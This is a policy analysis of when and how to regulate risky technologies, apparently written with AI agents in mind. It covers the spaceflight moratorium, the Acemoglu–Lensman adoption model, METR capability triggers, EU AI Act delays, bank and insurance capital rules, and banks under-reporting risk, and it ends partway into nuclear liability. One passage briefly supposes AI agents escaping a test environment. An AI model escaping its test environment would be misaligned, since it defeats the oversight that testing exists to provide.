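The US Congress chose to wait for evidence before regulating the safety of commercial spaceflight. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for eight years from writing most rules to protect the people on board. The agency could act only against a design or practice that had killed or seriously injured someone, or had come close to doing so. Supporters of this "learning period" feared that early rules would lock in spacecraft designs before anyone knew which ones worked best.

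In 2012 Congress extended the moratorium to 2015. SpaceShipTwo, a craft built for Virgin Galactic, broke up on a test flight in 2014, killing one of its pilots, but the following year Congress still granted the longest extension, to 2023. After several short extensions, a 2024 law moved the end to January 2028, so the moratorium, planned for 8 years, is due to last 23.

There was little to learn from for most of this time, because American companies did not fly paying passengers on their own spacecraft until 2021. The moratorium ended on a set date rather than after, for example, a certain number of flights. In 2015 Congress asked for a report on measures that might show when the industry was ready for rules, but it did not tie the end of the moratorium to any of them.

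Agents produce evidence much faster than spaceflight does, so a learning period for them could be far shorter. More importantly, spaceflight companies must warn passengers of the risks in writing and obtain their consent, and the FAA has always kept its power to protect people on the ground. The moratorium is therefore a precedent for letting informed customers take risks with their own agents, but not for suspending rules that protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

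### An economic model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster eventually reveals this, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

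When the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch if

N − O > μλη × [O / (r − g) + (d − 1) × N / (r − G)]

The left side is the immediate gain, where N and O are the sector's output under the new and the old technology. On the right, μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a real danger would become apparent, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket contains the long-run loss if the sector cannot switch back. In it, r is the rate at which society discounts the future, g and G are the growth rates of the old and the new technology, and d is the yearly damage as a multiple of N.

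The condition becomes easier to meet over time, because μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Sectors should therefore switch in order of how much damage a disaster would do, starting with the least. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure the technology is safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which a new technology has a 20% initial chance of causing a disaster. If it does, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear and does yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. They also assume that half of the sectors that have switched to the technology cannot go back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves productivity by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves productivity by 3.8% a year.

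When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage grows along with its abilities and a sector that can't stop using it loses more every year. Rapid growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay makes little difference. If the damage would be smaller than the new technology's own output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

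In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Social media platforms, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but regulators would need to know the likely damage in each one. They propose a simpler policy, in which low-risk sectors adopt freely and the riskiest wait until a set date. Such a policy might allow AI agents to book travel immediately but keep them from controlling power stations for some years. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation, although a badly chosen date or list of sectors could still do harm.

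The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The new technology in the example starts out no more productive than the old one, so delaying adoption loses almost nothing at first. If it started out more than 25% more productive, the formula implies that the safest sectors should switch immediately.

A more serious objection is that the model assumes people discover a danger at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. The economist Joshua Gans challenges this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He finds that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, particularly when users can still switch back, because it exposes problems sooner. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* finds that making companies liable for harm often works better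 than restricting them beforehand. That result is less reassuring for disasters, which may cost more than any company can pay.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. They also accept that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse. A company can discover before selling its agents that they can escape from a test environment, but it will probably find out how they handle confused customers only by letting customers use them. This is a good reason for limited trials with mandatory incident reports, which allow learning from use while keeping most of the economy able to switch back.

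### How quickly agents and standards change

METR measures agents' abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

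The EU's technical standards have moved much more slowly. A company that follows a "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research reports that the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The others are still in development, and by October the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

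White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that some European organisations argue they can't comply with the Act without the standards they were promised. The EU largely accepted this argument. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, citing late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties would have applied.

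The European Commission originally wanted a more flexible timetable. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) linked the starting date to the availability of standards or other support. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the Commission would have decided when enough support was available, and the duties would have begun 6 or 12 months later, with a final date in case it never made that decision.

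| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as education | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Two committees of the European Parliament rejected the flexible start in March 2026 because they thought it would create too much uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. Parliament then asked for fixed dates, and the final law uses the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. Companies can now plan with confidence, but the duties can't start sooner even if all the standards are ready by spring 2027.

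If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 22-fold during the EU's 16-month postponement of the duties for listed uses. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. Raposo wants lighter rules, but people who want stricter ones could make a similar complaint, because the delay does not adapt the Act to agents.

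Postponement also affects which systems the rules cover after the deadline. Under the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can usually keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to release products early, so more exempt systems will be in use when the rules take effect. The exemption may not last long for agents, since developers update them often, but companies and regulators will probably disagree about which updates are significant.

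EU law can move faster when the harm is plain and the remedy is simple. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. This ban did not have to wait for a standards committee, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the date of the regulation. The slow part of the AI Act is the technical detail, such as how to test a system's accuracy, which is also what companies know best.

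### Faster rules and who controls them

Legislatures have several ways to act faster, but each gives someone else more power to decide.

An agency can issue an interim rule first and take comments later. US agencies may do this when they have good cause to skip the usual consultation. Bank regulators acted early with crypto-assets, setting a strict capital requirement before most banks held many of them. An interim rule can become permanent because nobody has a reason to revisit it, as in the five-year case above. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders is one way to prevent this.

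A legislature can also write the main duty into law and let officials update the technical details. The European Union did this in the Omnibus by giving the Commission the power to relax parts of the AI Act for products already covered by other EU laws that protect people equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. This is much quicker than passing a new law each time, but deciding whether two laws protect people equally well goes beyond technical detail. Parliament and the Council can still object to the Commission's decisions.

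The Omnibus also moved discretion from the Commission to providers. It removed the Commission's power to impose a standard plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, so each provider can design its own. The Commission will publish only a voluntary template, which leaves providers mainly responsible for deciding what good monitoring involves.

A capability trigger imposes a duty once AI systems reach a certain level of ability. For instance, a law might require outside supervision of any agent with a time horizon above 100 hours. The requirement would take effect without a new vote as the technology advanced, and it would impose no burden if progress stopped before that point. Frontier safety frameworks already contain such triggers, but the companies that write them can remove them, as xAI did with the thresholds in its draft.

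A trigger depends on a good measurement, and METR warns that AI abilities are becoming harder to measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in estimating how long the tasks take people could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, an error of that size would set off the trigger about four months early or late.

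The choice of measurement could matter even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The extrapolated lengths of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of growth at METR's rate, and Naam finds that task lengths in OpenAI's work are growing more slowly than that. The duty would therefore begin now if the law used a benchmark, but at least a year and a half later if it used company data. Relying on company data would also give companies control over much of the evidence.

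Legislators can limit this discretion by naming the test in the law, having someone other than the developer run it, and allowing companies to challenge the result in court. They can also set a final date on which the duty begins even if nobody has declared the trigger met, as the Commission proposed for its high-risk rules.

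## How bank regulators set conservative capital requirements

Bank regulators have long experience with rules that depend on a company's own measurements. Since 2007, many countries have let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital the law requires them to have as a safety margin. Regulators later restricted this practice, and they never allowed it for the riskiest crypto-assets.

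### What capital does

Suppose a bank has made loans worth 100. It borrowed 92 of this from depositors and other creditors, and the remaining 8, which belongs to its owners, is the bank's capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the capital shrinks to 3 and the depositors are still safe. If they fail to repay 10, the owners lose everything and the bank owes 2 more than it has.

A bank lends out its capital, which is its owners' money, along with the money it borrows, rather than keeping it as cash in a vault. A capital requirement limits how much of its funding a bank can borrow, and separate rules cover how much cash it needs. Danielsson (2026) explains in *Financial Regulations*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, that capital is for unexpected losses, since banks make a separate allowance for the losses they expect in a normal year.

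A bank's owners have a reason to prefer less capital. If a bank has assets of 100 and a 5% chance each year of losing 12, owners who have put in 12 have an expected loss of 0.6 a year. If they have put in only 4, their expected loss is 0.2, because they can't lose more than their stake and creditors bear the other 8. Creditors would normally charge more interest for taking this risk. But depositors with government insurance have little reason to check how much capital their bank has, and large lenders may expect the government to rescue an important bank. These guarantees prevent needless panics, but they also make borrowing artificially cheap for banks.

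A bank's failure also hurts people who never dealt with it, for example when other banks stop lending and businesses can't pay their staff. Danielsson argues that nobody would believe a government that announced it would let banks fail like any other company. Once the losses are large enough, political pressure forces the authorities to step in, as it did in London in 1866 and in Argentina in the 1990s.

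### From fixed weights to banks' own models

The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. The committee cannot make law. According to its *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), it relies on its members' commitments, and each country has to write the standards into its own rules.

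The first agreement, Basel I (1988), introduced a formula that is still in use:

capital ≥ 8% × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Each A is the value of an asset and each w is its risk weight. The sum in brackets is the bank's risk-weighted assets.

| Asset worth 100 | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond of a highly rated government | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Home loan (Basel II standard weight) | 35% | 35 | 2.8 |
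| Loan to a company without a credit rating | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Crypto-asset in the strictest category | 1,250% | 1,250 | 100 |

Basel I had only five risk weights, from 0 to 100%, and every company loan had the highest. A bank so needed the same 8 of capital for a loan of 100 to a solid manufacturer as for a loan of 100 to a struggling restaurant, even though the restaurant would pay more interest. Banks could increase their profits by choosing the riskier borrower in each category.

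Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves if a supervisor approved their models. The main estimate is the chance that the borrower will default within a year. For a loan to a large company, with the standard values for the other inputs, an estimate of 1% gives a risk weight of about 92%, and 0.5% gives about 70%. On a loan of 100, the lower estimate reduces the required capital from 7.4 to 5.6.

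These models were expensive to run, and many banks ended up with more than 100 of them, so only the largest banks used this method while the others kept fixed weights. To compensate for the expense, regulators set the formula so that banks with their own models would need slightly less capital on average. The rules tied capital more closely to risk but also gave banks a reason to produce low estimates of risk.

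### What happened to banks' estimates

German banks moved to their own models one group of loans at a time because supervisors had to approve each model first. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this gradual change as a natural experiment. A company might have loans from two large banks, one that had already moved its loan to the new system and one that was still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default in the same year, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

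The banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29% lower for loans where the estimate affected required capital. This reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew how risky the borrowers were.

The data came from 1,603 German banks, of which 45 had applied to use their own models. For those 45, Behn and colleagues also compared the banks' estimates of defaults with the defaults that followed. Using the actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on the loans concerned by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The recession after 2008 might explain part of this gap, but the same banks did not underestimate defaults in this way on loans for which they were still waiting for approval to use their models.

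The banks do not seem to have lowered the default estimates on their old loans, since these did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system. The largest errors were in new loans. Estimates fell short of actual 2010 default rates by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. This is a problem for supervisors, who had approved the models partly on their past performance, because a model can do well on old loans and badly on the loans a bank makes once the model determines its capital.

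Banks also used their own models to calculate a figure called value at risk for their trading in shares, bonds and currencies. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Under the rules then in force, regulators multiplied this figure by the square root of 10 to cover a ten-day period, then multiplied the result by at least 3. This bank would have needed at least $474 million of capital.

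To discourage low estimates, regulators counted the days on which losses exceeded the reported figure. With five or more breaches in a year, the multiplier rose above 3, and with ten it reached 4. But suppose a bank reported $40 million when the true figure was $50 million. Its requirement would fall by $95 million to $379 million. Even at the highest multiplier, it would need $506 million, only $32 million more than if it had reported the true figure, and it would face that increase only after the breaches had occurred. A bank that is short of capital may therefore still choose to underreport.

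Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks understate their risk. They used 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. A correct model should produce about 0.63 breaches (days when losses exceed the model's estimate) a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but the average rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009.

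When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the average number. A bank's capital should not affect how often it has breaches, because if it takes more risk when it is short of capital, the risk figure it reports should rise too.

Some banks may have had both poor models and heavy losses because they were badly prepared for the financial crisis. To separate this innocent explanation from incentives, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the five-breach threshold. Banks just above it already faced closer supervision, so they had less to lose from further breaches. They had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to change that abruptly at five breaches, so incentives are the more convincing explanation, though the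 sample was only 16 banks.

All of these banks were bound by law, and supervisors had checked their models. A mandatory rule does not remove the problem of self-assessment if the firm still supplies the number that determines what it must do. The German study also found that the problem was worse when banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves.

Neither study shows that society would have been better off without the models. German banks that adopted them increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not, and Behn and colleagues did not try to weigh that benefit against the weaker safety margins.

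### Basel III

The crisis of 2008 showed that many banks had too little capital and that their models had underestimated risk. The Basel Committee responded with Basel III, agreed in two parts in 2010–2011 and 2017. Basel III kept the 8% minimum, added buffers on top, and required more of that minimum to be common equity, meaning the money shareholders have invested and the profits they have left in the bank.

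| Layer | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Common equity | 4.5% |
| Other capital, including some kinds of bonds | 3.5% |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% |
| Countercyclical buffer, which authorities raise in good times | 0–2.5% |
| Extra buffer for the largest global banks | 1–3.5% |

A bank that uses part of its conservation buffer still meets the minimum requirement but has to limit payments such as dividends. The buffer is meant to be available in bad times. Danielsson notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic banks were reluctant to use it, even though authorities encouraged them to, because they feared the limits on payments and the signal to investors. Large international banks also hold much more capital than required, with common equity averaging about 14% in 2025.

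Basel III also added a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. A bank's Tier 1 capital (common equity plus the bonds most like equity) must be at least 3% of its total exposures. Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000 with an average risk weight of 20%. Its risk-weighted assets are 200, and the risk-based rule requires Tier 1 capital of 6% of that, or 12. The leverage ratio requires 30, whatever risk weights the bank's models produce.

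A leverage ratio on its own would bring back the problem of Basel I, because a safe loan would need as much capital as a risky one. It works better combined with risk weights, which discourage a bank from choosing dangerous assets, while the leverage ratio limits the damage if the weights are wrong.

The 2017 agreement added a limit, called the output floor, on how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights. If the standard weights give a bank risk-weighted assets of 1,000, its total can't fall below 725, even if its own models produce a lower figure.

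| The bank's own models give | Figure it must use | Minimum capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 900 | 72 |
| 600 | 725 | 58 |
| 400 | 725 | 58 |

Without the floor, a bank that lowered its figure from 600 to 400 would need 16 less capital. With the floor, its requirement would stay the same, so it has no reason to report less than 725. But the floor does not correct a bank that reports 800 when the right figure is 900, and it requires too much capital from a bank whose loans are safe enough to justify 600. Regulators accepted this excess because they could not reliably tell careful banks from those that underestimated their risks.

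These rules have taken years to reach national law. The EU has applied most of the 2017 package since January 2025 but delayed the part on trading risk until 2027. The UK will start in January 2027, and the United States was still considering proposals in 2026. By March 2026, about three quarters of the committee's member jurisdictions had implemented the remaining reforms or were about to. *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) reports an estimate that the final rules would raise the largest global banks' Tier 1 requirements by 1.8%.

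### The rule for crypto-assets

Regulators based most risk weights on a long history of loans and defaults, but they had no such history for crypto-assets when the Basel Committee began to write a rule for them. Banks owned very few crypto-assets, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Global Banking Regulators Eye Capital Requirements for Banks Cryptoasset Exposures* (2021), but the committee worried about the market's size and rapid growth. The Financial Stability Institute's *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures* (2023) also lists unstable prices, fraud, cyberattacks, money laundering and legal uncertainty among the risks.

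The Basel Committee's *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures* (2022) sorts crypto-assets by whether they meet a set of conditions. A digital version of an ordinary bond, or a stablecoin (a token designed to hold a fixed value, such as one dollar) with reliable reserves and a regulated issuer, can qualify for roughly the same risk weight as the asset behind it. Assets that fail the conditions, including all unbacked ones such as bitcoin, need far more capital, with a risk weight of 1,250% in the strictest category.

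The committee chose a risk weight of 1,250% because the minimum capital ratio is 8%, and 8% of 1,250% is 100%. A bank must therefore hold at least as much capital as it has invested in the asset, so it could lose the whole investment without any loss to depositors. This doesn't require an estimate of how likely such a loss is, so regulators can use it when there is hardly any loss data. With the 2.5% conservation buffer, a holding of 100 needs capital of 131, which is more than the bank could lose on it.

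Large, heavily traded crypto-assets such as bitcoin can qualify for slightly milder treatment. A bank that owns $100 of bitcoin needs $100 of capital. But if it also holds $90 of contracts on a regulated exchange that gain value when bitcoin's price falls, it can subtract 65% of that $90 and needs only $41.50. To qualify, an asset must have had an average market value of at least $10 billion and daily trading of about $50 million over the previous year, and there must be enough data on its price. Banks can't use their own models for any of these assets. They should also generally keep their total holdings of them below 1% of Tier 1 capital, and must not exceed 2%.

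The committee was less strict about the smaller risk that the technology behind the safer crypto-assets might fail. It had proposed an extra charge for this risk, but after consultation it set the charge at zero and let authorities raise it if they saw weaknesses. So the committee acted before it had evidence when a bank might lose its whole investment, but waited for evidence on a risk it could deal with later.

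Companies complained during the 2022 consultation that the draft did not recognise how varied crypto-assets are, according to Clifford Chance's *Banks exposure to crypto* (2022). The committee made several changes, such as no longer requiring banks to get approval for each classification in advance, but it kept the 1,250% weight.

The standard affected banks before it was due to start. Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Surge Prompts Review of New Global Bank Crypto Rules* (2025) reports that, according to senior finance executives, banks had largely taken the standard as a signal to avoid crypto-assets. This kept possible losses small, as intended, but regulators also gained little experience of how banks would manage these assets, experience that could have helped them improve the rule.

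The rule fit stablecoins badly. Erik Thedéen, the committee's chair, told the Financial Times that the focus in 2022 had been "very much on the bitcoins of this world", according to Ledger Insights. The committee had excluded assets on permissionless blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can join, from the lower weights. A bank that needs no capital to hold an ordinary government bond could therefore need capital equal to the bond's full value to hold a digital version on such a ledger.

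Governments responded differently to the Basel standard on banks' cryptoasset exposures. A European Parliament committee voted in January 2023 for changes that reportedly included a temporary 1,250% risk weight, according to Mondaq's *BCBS standard on prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures*. The EU later adopted only part of the standard, leaving out the provisions on permissionless blockchains. PostTrade 360's *Global bank regulators to rethink crypto capital rules* reports that the United States and the UK said they would not apply the standard as written. In 2025, industry groups asked for a pause.

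The Basel Committee moved the starting date of its standard for banks' crypto exposures from January 2025 to January 2026. In November 2025 it agreed to speed up a review of parts of the standard. Thedéen, the committee's chair, said then that "a different approach" was needed but that regulators' differing views would make agreement difficult, according to PYMNTS's *Basel Chair Calls for New Crypto Rules for Banks*. In an update on 3 December 2026, the committee was still reviewing the standard, had not yet decided on any changes, and promised more news in the first quarter of 2027, according to FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026).

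This history offers evidence both for and against setting rules early. Regulators can set a defensible requirement without loss data by requiring enough capital to cover the worst case, and the 2022 standard listed points for the committee to reconsider. But the standard had no expiry date, so a strict requirement that suited bitcoin still formally applies to some very different assets. Changing it requires regulators to resolve their disagreements.

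### How much capital is enough

Under the leverage ratio alone, a bank can still borrow about 97% of the money it lends. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that owners should provide at least 20% to 30%, calculated without risk weights.

Bankers usually object that capital is expensive because shareholders expect a much higher return than depositors do. Admati and Hellwig answer that shareholders expect a high return because the bank has borrowed so much. If a bank earns 4% on its loans in an average year and pays 3% on what it borrows, funding more of those loans with debt raises its shareholders' average return.

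| | Capital of 5 | Capital of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest paid to creditors | 2.85 | 2.4 |
| Left for the owners | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| Owners' average return | 23% | 8% |
| Share of the owners' stake lost if the loans lose 4 | 80% | 20% |

With more capital, the owners earn a lower return but also take much less risk, so they should accept the lower return. In that case the bank's total funding cost stays at 4%. If the owners still insisted on 23% with capital of 20, the cost would rise to 7%. This argument, which goes back to a 1958 paper by Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, assumes no taxes or government guarantees. In reality, interest is tax-deductible, so with a 25% tax on profits, the bank would have to earn about 0.15 percentage points more on its loans if its capital rose from 5 to 20. The bank would also lose some of the benefit of government guarantees, but taxpayers would gain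 what it lost.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an increase in requirements in 2011, when European regulators told a group of large banks to raise their capital ratios to 9%. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) found that these banks did so by reducing their risk-weighted assets, partly by lending less, and not by raising new capital. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 and capital of 8 can reach 9% by adding 1 to its capital or by cutting those assets to about 89. Existing shareholders often prefer the cut, since part of the benefit of new capital goes to creditors. Admati and Hellwig would deal with this by stopping dividends and making banks issue shares until they have enough capital, which would make a cut in lending less likely but would not rule it out.

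Lending can also move to companies that are not subject to bank capital rules, such as private credit funds. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) found that US banks with less capital kept fewer of the large corporate loans they arranged, and that non-banks took over the loans. This shift may be an improvement if a fund's investors can bear the losses. If the fund has borrowed heavily from banks, much of the risk stays in the banking system but is harder for supervisors to see. In 2017, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis proposed raising large banks' capital to 23.5% of risk-weighted assets and, to address this concern, also taxing the borrowing of large non-bank lenders.

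In 2010, the Basel Committee roughly estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would reduce yearly economic output by about 0.09%, while a typical banking crisis would eventually cost about 63% of a year's output. On these figures, an extra point is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by more than about 0.14 percentage points. The Committee assumed that shareholders would not accept lower returns as banks became safer, so its cost estimate is too high if Admati and Hellwig are right. However, each extra point prevents fewer crises than the last, and there are few historical examples of banking systems with capital of 20 or 30%, which makes it hard to judge how far to raise requirements.

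Capital also can't prevent every failure. Credit Suisse had common equity of about 14% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, but it collapsed the following March because customers lost confidence and withdrew their money. The Swiss regulator then wiped out 16.5 billion francs of bonds that counted as capital, even though shareholders, who normally lose their money first, received shares in UBS. A Swiss court overturned this decision in October 2025, and the regulator has appealed. Disputes like this are one reason to prefer common equity, which absorbs losses without anyone ordering it.

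US regulators have moved away from stricter requirements. In 2023 they proposed rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, and banks campaigned hard against them. On 19 March 2026 the federal agencies proposed easing capital rules for banks of all sizes, according to Simpson Thacher lawyers writing on a Columbia Law School blog.

Wolak (2026) reports in *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes* that banking and housing groups want further changes. One complaint is the 250% risk weight on mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect payments on home loans. At the 8% minimum, a bank needs $20 of capital for every $100 of these rights. The groups also want the rules to start no earlier than 2028. The proposal has no starting date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) report in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that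 without one, banks' risk teams will struggle to get the money and staff to prepare.

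## Safety margins in insurance, nuclear power and aviation

Insurers, nuclear operators and aircraft makers must also keep a margin beyond what they expect to need, but their regulators define it differently from bank regulators. An EU insurer must have enough capital to survive a very bad year. American nuclear operators must help pay for one another's accidents, and an aircraft's wings must be stronger than any normal flight requires.

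### A one-in-200-year loss

An insurer collects premiums first and pays claims later, so it must set money aside for the claims it expects. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers since 2016, this reserve is a best estimate of future claims plus a "risk margin", roughly the extra that another insurer would charge to take over the obligations. The insurer also holds capital, separate from the reserve, to cover unexpected losses.

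An insurer needs enough capital to absorb a year's losses with 99.5% probability, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. For example, an insurer with assets of 130 and a reserve of 100 has capital of 30. If there is a 0.5% chance that it will lose more than 20 in the coming year, it needs capital of 20 and has 10 to spare. The requirement does not depend on how far losses would exceed 20 in that one year in 200, so a possible loss of 21 counts the same as an equally unlikely loss of 200.

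No insurer has 200 years of comparable records, and 30 years of data have only a 14% chance of including a 1-in-200-year loss. Insurers therefore have to assume how often extreme losses occur when they calculate how much capital they need to survive one. For example, if an insurer's yearly results have a standard deviation of 10 and follow a bell curve, it needs capital of about 26 to cover unexpected losses. If they have the same standard deviation but follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common alternative in which extreme years are more frequent, it needs about 34. Thirty years of results would often fit both distributions.

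### Standard formula or internal model

Insurers can use a standard formula or apply for permission to use an internal model. The standard formula calculates the capital needed for each kind of risk and then combines the results, allowing for the fact that not everything goes wrong at once. For two risks that need capital of A and B on their own, the combined requirement is

√(A² + B² + 2ρAB)

where ρ is the assumed correlation between them. If each risk needs 10, the total is 20 when ρ is 1, 17.3 when ρ is 0.5, and 15.8 when ρ is 0.25.

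*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) lowers the assumed correlation between two investment risks from 0.5 to 0.25: a fall in interest rates and a rise in the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. In the historical data, the largest movements in the two did not happen together. An insurer equally exposed to both will need about 9% less capital to cover them, with the same investments.

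The regulation also corrects an error in the other direction. The standard formula assumed that interest rates could not fall below zero, or fall further if they were already negative. The European Central Bank had cut one of its main rates below zero in June 2014, before Solvency II took effect, but the correction applies only from January 2027. A standard formula is hard for one insurer to manipulate, but an error in it affects every insurer that uses it.

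An internal model suits an insurer with an unusual business, such as covering only storm damage in a single region. It also gives the insurer the same reason to underestimate risk that banks had. Supervisors can ask for the standard formula's result for comparison and add a surcharge if a model is inadequate, but Solvency II has no automatic minimum like the output floor for banks.

Insurers' safety margins are shrinking for reasons that have little to do with new evidence about claims. The European Commission calls some of the existing settings "overly conservative" and expects insurers to invest the freed capital in areas such as defence and green technology. An earlier directive had already cut the risk margin by about 21%. EIOPA must report by the end of 2028 on how insurers used the capital, including whether they paid more of it to shareholders. After many years without a disaster,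 it is hard to tell whether a margin is excessive or just hasn't been needed yet.

### The American ladder

US state regulators adopted risk-based capital requirements in the early 1990s, after a series of insurance failures. Their formula also turns an insurer's risks into an amount of capital, but the law sets a specific intervention for each level of shortfall. The authorised control level is half the amount the formula produces. The table shows what happens to an insurer whose authorised control level is $100 million.

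| Insurer's capital | What follows |
|---|---|
| $200 million or more | Usually nothing, unless the insurer is below $300 million and its results are getting worse |
| $150–200 million | The insurer must explain the shortfall and submit a plan to correct it |
| $100–150 million | The regulator also examines the insurer and orders corrections |
| $70–100 million | The regulator may take control |
| Below $70 million | The regulator must take control, with a delay of up to 90 days if recovery looks likely |

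Without such a ladder, a regulator has personal reasons to wait. Closing an insurer causes job losses, bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas a weak insurer given more time might recover. But waiting also lets the owners gamble. If an insurer with capital of 2 makes an investment that is equally likely to gain or lose 20, the owners either gain 20 or lose 2. On average they gain 9, at the expense of the policyholders or the fund that protects them.

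Under the ladder, regulators start intervening while an insurer still has capital to protect, and the first steps are mild enough that taking them requires little courage. Because the law states the threshold, an insurer will also struggle to argue in court that the regulator singled it out. Once capital falls to the lowest step, the regulator can no longer choose to wait for long.

This system of intervention depends on the capital ratio being accurate. In *Insolvency Experience, Risk-Based Capital, and Prompt Corrective Action in Property-Liability Insurance* (1995), Cummins, Harrington and Klein applied the risk-based capital formula to insurers from the years around its introduction. Fewer than half of those that later failed had ratios low enough to trigger any regulatory step. These steps limit delay once the ratio shows a problem, but they can't help with a company whose reported figures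 look healthy.

Solvency II has fewer levels of intervention. An insurer that falls below the main capital requirement has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to carry it out. If it falls below a lower minimum and can't recover within three months, it loses its licence.

### Shared liability for nuclear accidents

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, commercial nuclear power was so new that insurers had no accident record to base prices on. Companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Act limited their liability and required them to arrange money for victims in advance.

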